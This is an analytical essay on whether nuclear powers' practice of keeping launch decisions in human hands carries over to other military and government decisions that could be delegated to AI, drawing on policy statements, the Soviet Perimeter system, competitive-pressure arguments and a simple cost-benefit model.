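# Does restraint over nuclear launch carry over to other military and state decisions that could be handed to AI?

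## What nuclear powers have kept in human hands

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to watch for attack, decide whether to use its nuclear weapons, and send the order to the forces that hold them. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. States have used computers in these systems since the Cold War, mainly to detect missiles and carry messages. But there is no public evidence that any of the nine has given a machine the authority to decide on a launch. Launch restraint means keeping that decision with people.

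Human control over nuclear launch is of wider interest now that armed forces are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into targeting, air defense and intelligence work, and civilian agencies are using it to help run public services. Short deadlines are a common reason for handing a decision to a machine, yet governments have kept the launch decision in human hands even though they may have only minutes to make it. Whether they could do the same elsewhere depends first on what exactly they have kept under human control.

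### Deciding, advising and standing by

Suppose satellites detect missiles launched from a rival's territory, and the threatened state must decide whether to fire its own missiles before the warheads land. Computers might compare the sensor readings, estimate where the warheads will fall and list possible replies, from which the president picks one. This is decision support, in which a machine informs or recommends and a person decides. If the computer's finding that an attack is under way instead triggers the reply without anyone deciding on that attack, the state has practiced delegation, in which a machine's output takes effect without a person deciding on the particular case. It is still delegation if people carefully wrote the computer's rules ten years earlier.

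Military writers usually describe human control over a launch in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, no missile leaves until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the missiles leave at the end of a countdown unless a person stops them. With the human out of the loop, they leave and nobody can intervene. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, takes its definition of "in the loop" from the US Department of Defense, which in 2012 tied it to an operator's selecting and authorizing specific targets. If the officer on duty hesitates, an on-the-loop system launches and an in-the-loop system does not, which is why an on-the-loop system counts as delegation even though a person is watching it.

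Predelegation means that a president authorizes lower-ranking commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as when the capital has been destroyed and nobody there answers. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders this kind of authority in the late 1950s. A human still decides whether to use the weapons, though not the person the constitution or the voters intended.

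### From warning to launch

The American procedure has the fullest public record. It starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the objects in flight. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes these early-warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the data and assessing the threat.

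That assessment is the first point at which a person must act, and a false alarm in 1983 shows why it matters. The Soviet Union's partly automated Oko satellite system malfunctioned and indicated incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) use the case to illustrate the danger of immature warning systems.

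If a warning still appears credible after assessment, officers connect the president with military commanders and advisers in an emergency conference, and a commander sets out the options, most of which planners prepared long before. The president then chooses, and may consult anyone but needs nobody's consent. To give the order, he identifies himself with codes from a card he carries. This step, called authentication, confirms that the order is genuine but doesn't assess whether it is wise. Officers at a command center turn the order into a short coded message and transmit it. Crews in missile silos and submarines check the message against their own codes and, if these match, carry out the launch together. After launch, the process is automated again. The guidance system steers the missile to its target, and nobody can call it back.

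People are therefore involved at every stage from warning to launch, but some have much more to decide than others. The president and the operators who assess the warning exercise judgment. The officers who authenticate the order and the crews who execute it mostly verify, because they are trained to establish that an order is valid and then obey it. Their presence guards against a forged or accidental launch but offers little protection against a valid order based on bad information.

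A missile launched from one continent at another flies for about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine near the coast flies for considerably less. Detecting the missile, assessing the threat and transmitting the order all use up part of that time. In *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that US forces are set up so that a president could have ten minutes to decide. A retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, whom Su and colleagues quote, put his country's reaction time at "within a few minutes". The shortest figure comes from an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said after the fighting with India in May 2025 that his side had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

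The ten-minute figure applies only to a state that plans to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive, a posture called launch on warning or launch under attack. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, keeps that option open but does not rely on it. It says American forces can absorb a first attack and still reply, and that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation". Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writing that leaders might have minutes in a launch-on-warning case and days or weeks in others. The deadline is therefore partly a choice. A state whose submarines are likely to survive can wait, while a state that fears losing its whole arsenal in the first strike has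 much less room to wait. This matters for the competitive argument, which claims that rivalry forces states to delegate to AI because those that keep slower human decisions lose.

AI is meanwhile entering the early stages of the sequence, detection and warning. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi also reports Pentagon plans for tools to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought its spread into neighboring systems "all but certain". He may have underestimated what states intend. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast conversation with two former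 US officials, Chris McGuire calls the slogan of keeping AI out of nuclear command "profoundly wrong". He expects large benefits in early warning and detection, and would reserve for the president only the decision to use the weapons.

### What governments have promised

The rule of human control is the stated commitment that people, not machines, decide on the use of a weapon. Its most demanding version for nuclear weapons dates from 2022. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They presented this as long-standing policy and, as Shanahan points out, did not mention AI. In its posture review that October, the United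 States made a commitment of nearly the same scope, promising a human "in the loop" for presidential decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Britain had already declared in June that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems.

McGuire recalls in ChinaTalk that he proposed an American commitment of this sort at the White House in 2021. Defense officials found the idea odd, he says, and it got into the review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. By his account, the armed forces did not have to give up any capability they wanted. If so, the commitment is weaker evidence that states can resist the temptation to use such capabilities.

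In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, but that he would not call it an agreement. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* found it still unclear whether either country had acted on the statement.

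The two formulas would treat warning software differently. A program might discard a radar track as false before any operator has looked at it. Under the 2022 wording, there is a good case that this is an action "critical to informing" a decision, and that a person must have a part in it. The Biden–Xi sentence would permit it, and would also permit a program that assessed the whole attack and recommended a response, as long as a person made the final choice. The 2022 wording is broader, but as Su and colleagues observe, no government has fully spelled out which actions are critical, so an outsider could not easily tell when a state had broken its word.

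Congress wrote a third version into the US defense act for 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), under which the use of AI should leave intact the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions." A person has to do something, so an officer who merely fails to stop a countdown would not satisfy the principle. The policy clause has no comparable requirement for the information that reaches the president. In the same section, Congress expressly welcomed AI in early-warning networks, with a caution about security.

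The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), but several governments restated their positions in national reports. The Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. This drops the words "all actions critical to" from the earlier US wording, which may be only an editing change. France referred back to the 2022 paper. Russia's report said that the president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons and that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" in the nuclear field, according to *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter commentary whose writer knew of no earlier Russian statement like it. The language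 is firm but does not identify the tasks that people must perform. In December 2024, the commander of Russia's missile forces had been more guarded, saying that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", a judgment that could change with the technology.

Besides speaking jointly with Washington, China issued a white paper in November 2025 that assigns humans "the ultimate responsibility" and calls for human control of all relevant weapon systems. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and in October, as News India Times reported, an Indian delegate told a UN committee that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans". Pakistan, which has perhaps the least warning time of any nuclear power, supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. It also endorsed the outcome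 document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the more demanding "critical to informing" wording.

In October 2025, Su and colleagues listed the two remaining states, Israel and North Korea, among the countries without a clear official stance, and the Arms Control Association's July 2026 review has no entry for either. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so outsiders can infer little from its silence. North Korea's case is more troubling because its 2022 law on nuclear forces, which places them under Kim Jong Un's sole command, also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to launch, which would be predelegation, or that a technical mechanism would trigger the strike. The public text does not specify which.

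All of these are declarations, and no outsider can inspect the systems they cover. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and no active talks on putting the principle into practice. Efforts to get further include votes at the United Nations and an understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026. The promises may also cover less time than they seem to. McGuire's red line applies to the first use of nuclear weapons. Once a nuclear war has begun, he expects that people will delegate decisions and that AI may make some of them.

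### The Soviet Perimeter system

One Cold War system came close to taking the launch decision out of human hands. By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they had ordered retaliation. They responded with Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former insiders, in particular Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Soviet nuclear communications. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on Yarynich's testimony.

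On that account, the system lay dormant until the leadership activated it in a crisis. Its sensors then looked for physical signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, radiation and ground shocks, while the system checked whether its communication links with the high command still worked. If explosions had occurred and the links were dead, Perimeter automatically passed launch authority to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew, not the system, had to launch a set of command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. As these flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to any surviving missiles, and no further human decisions were needed. Hoffman reports that the Soviet side considered a fully automatic version, with no crew, and rejected it.

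Perimeter was predelegation, as defined above, with a machine to verify the conditions. The leadership decided in advance to let certain officers launch under certain circumstances, and equipment determined whether those circumstances existed. The transfer of authority was delegation in the full sense, since nobody ruled on it at the time, but the launch was not, because a person still had to act before any rocket left.

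The officers would have been underground, cut off from their superiors, with instruments indicating a nuclear attack on their country and a set procedure to follow. They would have had little means of checking the instruments. This kept a human in the loop, but arguably not in the way most people imagine when a government promises human control. The evidence is also thin, resting more on recollection than on released documents. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but its present design is secret.

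Still, the case is consistent with launch restraint. The Soviet leadership could have removed the last human step and, if Hoffman's sources are right, chose not to. Automating part of the sequence also had a purpose besides speed. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning, so Yarynich could defend Perimeter as a way to take pressure off leaders and give them more time to think.

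On the public evidence, nuclear powers have kept the decision to launch in human hands, while machines supply much of the information before it and carry out most of the steps after it. This decision almost never arises, its consequences could be catastrophic, recent wars offer no experience of it, and there is a strong norm against using the weapons at all. If those features account for the restraint, nuclear launch is a special case, and we can infer little from it about shooting down missiles, going to war or paying out welfare benefits. It is a model for what people can expect elsewhere only if states could show the same restraint without those features.

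## The argument from nuclear launch to other decisions

The main reason to doubt that states could show the same restraint elsewhere is competition. The fullest version of this argument is in a paper about economies, cultures and governments in general, but the version about war is older.

### How rivalry could force delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Institutions would hand over one task after another because machines did each of them better or more cheaply. Those who resist, the paper argues, "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." A company that insisted on strict human oversight would lose ground to one that did not. States would feel the same pressure, since a country that relied on people for defense or economic planning might fall behind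 one that gave AI more power.

Kulveit and colleagues expect laws that require human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value such a law gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. And if only some countries adopt it, those that refused may have the most powerful economies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios, pointing out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving, the pressure to hand over more tasks would presumably ease.

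Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, makes a narrower argument about speed, which he set out in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) and has developed since. The argument starts from defenses that navies already have. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, that US warships have a mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it on. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he describes a next step in which drone swarms would confront defenders with more shifting threats than people can respond to. Defenders would automate in turn, and both sides would end up trusting systems they could no longer supervise.

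Scharre thinks this kind of fighting may be thirty or forty years away on land, at sea and in the air, but much closer in cyberspace. He worries most about a "flash war", like the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused in stock markets. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but armies have no agreed way to stop a flash war.

The two versions need different assumptions. Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that machines will do the work better than people, while Scharre's argument requires only that they be faster. He quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. In Scharre's version, a state might delegate to a system it considered worse than its own officers. Scharre is also less certain of the outcome. He thinks armed forces can choose how they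 use a technology, but he expects strong pressure to remove people "at least in certain kinds of scenarios".

Nuclear launch looks like such a scenario. The rivals had minutes to decide and faced destruction if they were too slow, and the Soviet Union had considered a launch system with no crew. If rivalry forces states to delegate any decision, it should have forced them to delegate this one, but as far as outsiders know, it has not.

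Defenders of the competitive argument can reasonably reply that delegation spreads where it brings an advantage, and that firing a few minutes sooner brings little against an enemy whose submarines will fire back anyway. Scharre says that the United States would have no reason to automate launch just because another country had. He compares biological weapons, which he thinks Washington would not want even if rivals had secret programs, because the risk of blowback is too high. Defenders also claim only that rivalry will force delegation eventually. Rivalry removes slow decision-makers only when they lose, and no state has yet lost a nuclear war because its leaders took too long. The nuclear record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that rivalry always forces delegation, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it eventually does so wherever speed brings an advantage.

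### Launch restraint as a template

According to the template argument, the hopeful reading of the record, nuclear rivals kept the launch decision with people even though they had strong reasons to want fast decisions. On this view, their reasons for doing so also apply to other decisions, so people can keep those too.

It is hard to find anyone who makes the full argument from restraint over nuclear launch to restraint over other decisions, though more writers are sympathetic to it. Bryson (2026), in *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*, tells NATO members and their partners that they can maintain human control of AI, including military AI. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants meaningful human control throughout the US Defense Department, but mentions the nuclear rule only as an example of how widely people use the phrase "human in the loop". Scharre would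 like every nuclear power to accept the rule "regardless of what we do with autonomous weapons", which separates it from the question of other weapons.

The defense analyst Peter Singer doubts that the reasons for speed were so strong. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he writes that armed forces adopt AI to save money, time or staff, or to get better at things they do badly, and he sees none of those pressures in nuclear warfighting. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly picked in advance. In his analogy, an army needs AI to find a needle in a moving haystack, but not to set fire to a haystack sitting in a field.

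But Singer also describes maneuvering hypersonic missiles that could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to under ten. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that a state might automate launch when it fears that a first strike would kill its leaders, when it fears a very rapid conventional defeat, or when it is losing a war and wants its nuclear threats to be believable. They also cite two analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build a dead hand of its own. That proposal is evidence against the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting the launch decision to a computer. So there was pressure to automate, but it fell mostly on states that feared for their leaders or their forces. A state with well-hidden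 submarines had less reason to automate, so its decision not to is weaker evidence of restraint.

Human control of the decision may also amount to nominal approval, in which a person formally approves but lacks the time, information or standing to refuse. The Texas National Security Review article describes a hypothetical warning chain with no humans in it, which starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader is in the loop but knows only what the system has reported.

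The best reply is that people have disbelieved their machines, for reasons that the machines did not supply. Scharre writes that Petrov distrusted the Soviet satellite system because it was new, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and called the radar stations, which saw nothing. In November 1979 an American warning computer treated a training tape as live data. A realistic tape reproduces everything that the sensors would show in a real attack, so recognizing the error took someone who could look beyond the sensors. Both incidents are more than forty years old, and officers today may have fewer independent sources to check.

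The step from nuclear launch to other decisions is the weakest in the argument, because it depends on which reasons for restraint one has in mind. Scharre's reasons include that nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like, that nobody can test a predictive system against real ones, and that people understand the moral stakes. He applies similar reasoning to a drone watching a man in a dark alley. AI may well become better than people at telling whether the man is holding a rifle or a rake, since engineers can collect thousands of images and score the answers. Judging whether a man with a rifle is an enemy is much harder, because in some places civilians carry rifles against bandits, and Scharre would be cautious about using AI for that. On this reasoning, the nuclear precedent applies to judging whether the man is an enemy, but not to identifying what he is holding. Someone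 who favors the template argument can accept this, but has to make the case for each decision separately.

### Launch restraint as an outlier

According to the outlier argument, we should not expect restraint over nuclear launch to carry over to other decisions, because it depends on several features acting together and few other decisions have them all.

Singer comes closest to stating the argument in full. He lists several reasons for keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions: the lack of training data from nuclear wars, the difficulty of building AI that an enemy cannot fool, existing laws and agreements, the certainty of a public outcry, and the self-confidence of political leaders. Conventional war, in contrast, gives armies strong reasons to use AI. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. Singer also cites a study of over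 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

Schwartz and Horowitz hold a view related to Singer's, but they are judging danger rather than predicting what governments will do. They write that automated launch would carry "large and unique risks" compared with other AI-powered weapons. They add that autonomy can help a drone withstand electronic warfare, and that a drone's mistake does far less damage. The Pentagon has made the same distinction in its policies. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), the Pentagon's strategy and policy documents mentioned a human in the loop only once, in the nuclear posture review.

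Singer's reasons for restraint over launch may not all be necessary, however. He says elected leaders would not defer to an AI even on Supreme Court nominations. A nomination doesn't kill anyone or break a taboo, so if he is right, at least one of his reasons applies without most of the others, and launch is less of an exception than he suggests. He could reply that presidents are not pressed to choose a judge within ten minutes. We have not seen how firmly leaders would keep control of nominations if delay could lose them a war.

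People can also disagree about how few decisions resemble nuclear launch. Going to war is rare and can be catastrophic, and leaders cannot rehearse it with real consequences. Supporters of the outlier argument can accept this, since a few exceptions leave their general claim intact. But if those exceptions include the choice between war and peace, launch restraint is a guide to some of the most important decisions states make, even if these are a tiny share of the total.

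### If control weakens even there

Some people draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same case. They argue that human control over nuclear decisions is already weakening, even though nuclear command is the most rehearsed and best protected decision system that states have. In their view, other systems face the same pressures with less protection, so they will lose human control sooner. The full argument appears mainly in informal writing about AI risk, but researchers have supplied much of the material for it.

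A writer for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, draws on the psychology of "social loafing", the tendency of people to put in less effort when others share their task. Officers who monitor warnings alongside a machine may watch less carefully, dismiss information that contradicts the machine, or stop looking for such information. The Texas National Security Review article adds the risk of automation bias, undue deference to a computer's conclusions.

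These are reasons to expect human control to weaken, but they don't show that it has. Nuclear command has used computers for decades, and a study that Singer quotes concludes that these systems have involved "automation but not autonomy". A decline would be hard to detect, because secrecy would hide it and the record looks the same whether or not an officer thought before approving.

A different objection to the claim about rehearsal is that missile crews constantly practice verifying and obeying orders, which does little to teach them to doubt. No crew has learned how its procedures work in a nuclear war. A unit that does its real job every week may be better at noticing when a machine is wrong. However, the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 were real events for the people on duty, and people did catch the errors.

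The remaining assumption is that other systems are less well protected than nuclear command. Some have a protection that nuclear command lacks, which is the chance to make a mistake, notice it and change course. Scharre recalls that the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After the second incident, the military effectively took Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. People could regain control because the error was visible and the war went on. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the pessimists' reply. It warns that when decision times are short and machines outpace human thought, the people who are supposed to supervise a system become rubber stamps. That is a serious worry in combat, but much less of one in an office where an official can take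 a week over a file and a court can reverse the result.

The template and worse-elsewhere arguments are less opposed than they seem. A state can keep formal launch authority with humans while the judgment behind launch decisions gets worse, and outsiders have far better evidence about who holds that authority than about how good the judgment is.

### What one case can support

People who cite launch restraint may want to conclude that restraint is possible, that it is likely, or that other institutions can copy the nuclear rule. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

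If even one state under severe time pressure has kept the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people for decades, then rivalry does not always force states to hand such decisions to machines. This matters because talk of an unstoppable race can discourage governments from trying to keep people in charge. However, outsiders cannot inspect the launch systems, and no nuclear war has fully tested them.

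To show that restraint is likely, one would need to collect decisions that states were under pressure to delegate, including those they did delegate, and count how often they held back. Picking launch because restraint held there doesn't show how often it holds. The nine nuclear powers also aren't nine independent observations, because they watch one another and own the same kind of weapon, and several made their promises jointly.

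The rule is harder to copy when people have less time and information. A president who receives a warning has advisers on the line and, with luck, several sources of information, while a soldier whose battery is tracking a dozen rockets has one screen and seconds to decide. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that someone in the soldier's position, who knows no more than the system does, cannot reliably correct its individual decisions. It recommends building human judgment into the design and having operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, warns that placing a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. A state might therefore control its air defenses by deciding where they operate, what they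 may shoot at and when the crew must switch them off. This still delegates the decision about each rocket, but within limits that people set.

### Features that always occur together

Every case of restraint over nuclear launch involves the same four conditions: catastrophic stakes, rarity, no combat feedback (evidence from use in war about whether a system works and gives an advantage) and the nuclear taboo (the norm against using the weapons at all). Nobody can tell from this record which condition produced the restraint, or whether there would have been restraint without any of them. Researchers call this problem confounding. A clinic would have the same problem working out which drug helped if it gave every patient the same four drugs and they all recovered.

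One kind of explanation is that states keep a decision with people if it has certain features, and otherwise do not. The four features of launch allow sixteen such explanations, ranging from one that requires all four (the outlier argument in its purest form) to one that requires none (the template argument in its boldest form). All sixteen predict what we observe about launch. A tenth nuclear power would not help us choose between them, because its launch decision would have the same four features. The list of features may also be incomplete, since survivable forces and unreliable sensors are further candidates.

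A useful test case would be a decision that shares some features with nuclear launch but lacks others. A machine must be able to make the decision, and there must be real pressure to let it. Otherwise, human control is only a habit that nobody has challenged. The ratings below are rough, but they help identify such decisions.

| Decision | Catastrophic stakes | Rare | Little combat feedback | Taboo on the weapon |
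|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Going to war | Often | Yes | Partly | No |
| Attacking a rival's satellites | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shooting down incoming missiles | Sometimes | Not in wartime | No | No |
| Blocking a cyberattack | Seldom | No | No | No |
| Paying welfare benefits | No | No | Does not apply | No |

Attacks on satellites come closest to a controlled comparison, because the stakes might approach those of a nuclear launch without the nuclear taboo. The Texas National Security Review article describes a hypothetical AI with authority to launch nonnuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might see a strategic threat, and the fighting could escalate. If states under pressure still left this decision to people, the taboo could not be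 essential to restraint. Handing the decision to software would suggest that the taboo matters more, though the lower stakes might also explain the choice.

Cyber defense is a less useful test than it first appears. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* reports that competition is already forcing choices in cyber defense that could be put off in the debate over physical weapons, partly because cyber operations put fewer lives directly at risk. In an industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack exploiting it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If defenders respond by automating, the low stakes could be the reason, but so could the fact that cyber defense is routine, gives constant feedback or breaks no taboo.

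### Power that rulers keep for themselves

Perhaps none of the four features explains the restraint. Rulers may keep the launch decision because it gives them personal power, and people who have fought their way to the top of a state don't give power away. Singer relies heavily on this explanation. He thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on human control because neither would ever have considered the alternative, and he expects autocrats to be even more possessive. He notes that under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that leaders are often "loath to cede personal control" over crucial decisions.

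If this is right, restraint should extend to other decisions that rulers make personally and that give them power over other people, such as going to war. Rulers would also guard decisions to dismiss generals, appoint judges and declare a state of emergency, even when little was at stake. The explanation does not cover shooting down a missile, choosing one target among thousands or approving a benefit claim, because rulers rarely make those decisions themselves.

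The same motive could even speed up the delegation of decisions of that kind. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human officials build independent power bases, take bribes and sometimes refuse orders out of personal conviction, whereas AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do none of this. Singer sees a similar wish for obedience in China's military plans for machines that carry out orders from Beijing. A ruler who cared only about power would keep the decisions at the top and automate the jobs below, including those of officers like Petrov, whose doubts might save the ruler from a terrible mistake.

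The historical record only partly fits this explanation, because predelegation gives some of that power away. Perimeter is easy to reconcile with it, since leaders who were dead or cut off would have had no power left to guard. Eisenhower's case is harder to reconcile, because he delegated part of his authority while in office, though only for emergencies.

Attachment to power could even favor automating the launch itself. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that other states may be more likely to believe claims of automated launch from autocrats known to distrust their own military. A ruler who expects to die in a first strike must leave retaliation to a subordinate or a machine, and one who fears a coup may prefer the machine.

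To tell whether rulers withhold decisions from AI because the stakes are high or because they want to keep power, one would compare minor decisions that they guard closely with grave ones that they leave to others. If presidents insisted on choosing every ambassador themselves but let software order attacks on satellites, power would be the better explanation. The decision to go to war cannot settle the question alone, because it is both among the gravest a state can take and among those rulers are least willing to share.

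## Catastrophic and irreversible stakes, and the decision to go to war

The most intuitive explanation for launch restraint is that a mistaken launch could kill tens of millions of people and nobody can call a missile back, so states keep the decision with people. If that is the whole explanation, we should expect similar restraint over other decisions where a mistake would be about as bad, most obviously the decision to go to war. But high stakes can also give states a reason to automate a decision.

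### What makes a mistake catastrophic

A loss is irreversible if nothing can undo it, and catastrophic if it is large enough to threaten a society's ability to function. Losses often have only one of these properties. The death of a single driver at a checkpoint is irreversible but not catastrophic in this sense. A cyberattack that shut a country's banks for a month could be catastrophic even if the banks later restored nearly all the accounts.

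Nuclear launch is different because a mistake could also destroy the institutions that would otherwise correct it, so states can't rely on learning from the first one. After the Patriot accidents of 2003, the armed forces could still act on what had gone wrong. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but governments can still change the rules after each one.

### When delegation would be worth the risk

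A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. If we count every gain and loss in lives, a state should delegate a decision when

qB + k > fL

Here q is the chance, in a given year, of an emergency in which people would be too slow, and B is the loss that machine speed would then avoid. The yearly burden of keeping a person in the decision, such as staff and delay, is k. Delegation adds f wrongful actions per year beyond those that people would have committed anyway, and L is the loss from each one. Delegation does more harm than good when f exceeds the break-even rate, f* = (qB + k)/L.

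The numbers below are invented for illustration, and k is set to zero. In the first case, a warship in combat may have to shoot down incoming missiles. It has a crew of 300, and the worst likely mistake is shooting down an airliner carrying 150 people.

| | Warship in combat | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that people would be too slow (q) | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Lives that speed then saves (B) | 300 | 1 million |
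| Lives that one wrongful action costs (L) | 150 | 100 million |
| Expected lives saved per year (qB) | 150 | 1,000 |
| Break-even rate (f*) | 1 a year | 1 in 100,000 years |

The warship's result means that a state could accept mistakenly shooting down one airliner a year. This sounds callous, but a ship that relied on slower human reactions would lose as many of its own crew on average. A nuclear launch system that fired wrongly once in a thousand years would be a hundred times too dangerous, and nobody could watch one for long enough to show that it was safe enough.

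When k is zero, the higher stakes alone don't explain the difference between the two break-even rates, because multiplying both B and L by a thousand leaves the break-even rate unchanged. The rates differ by a factor of 100,000 because the warship needs machine speed 500 times as often, and speed saves 200 times as many lives for each life that a mistake would cost. The size of L matters mainly when the case for delegation is convenience. Savings on staff might justify automating a minor decision, but they are almost negligible compared with 100 million lives.

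Setting B at one million assumes that the state could retaliate anyway, so firing a few minutes sooner saves comparatively few people. A state that expected to lose its whole arsenal in a first strike would choose different numbers. If q is 0.01 and B is 50 million, the break-even rate rises to once in 200 years, which is still demanding but 500 times less so. This fits the Soviet leaders' decision to build Perimeter.

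The model treats q as fixed, though handing launch to a machine might deter an attack or frighten a rival into striking first. It also ignores how a rival's machines could affect how often one's own go wrong. Because the model works with averages, 100 million deaths in a day count the same as 100 million spread over centuries, yet only the deaths in a day could end a state's ability to correct itself. The model also counts lives equally, which governments may not do. If the sailors are its own citizens and the airline passengers are foreigners, a government might set L well below 150. Finally, the model leaves out that some people would object to letting a machine decide whom to kill even if it killed fewer people, whatever the value of f.

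### The case for a faster response

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019) argue that the stakes are a reason to automate. They start from the shrinking time for a decision. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States, whereas a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and low-flying cruise missiles might escape detection. An enemy that believed the president could not respond in time might be more willing to attack.

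Their remedy was a system in which the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. AI would then detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. They pointed out that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

The proposal was more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin also discussed making American missiles mobile so that more would survive, striking first on intelligence that an attack was coming, and placing weapons close to rivals so that the rivals would feel the same time pressure and negotiate. They admitted that AI's "failures are numerous" and that no program could learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as programs have learned the board game Go. They also wrote that whether the United States built the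 system was not their primary concern.

Five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they made a more definite proposal. Each new president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack, and he would decide. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to one of his choices and authorize that response on its own. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy he had done so.

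They say this system "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority" because the president has picked every response. That is true of manual mode, which is decision support. Automatic mode is delegation, because although the president has chosen a response to, say, 200 incoming missiles, nobody decides whether the missiles that the sensors report are real.

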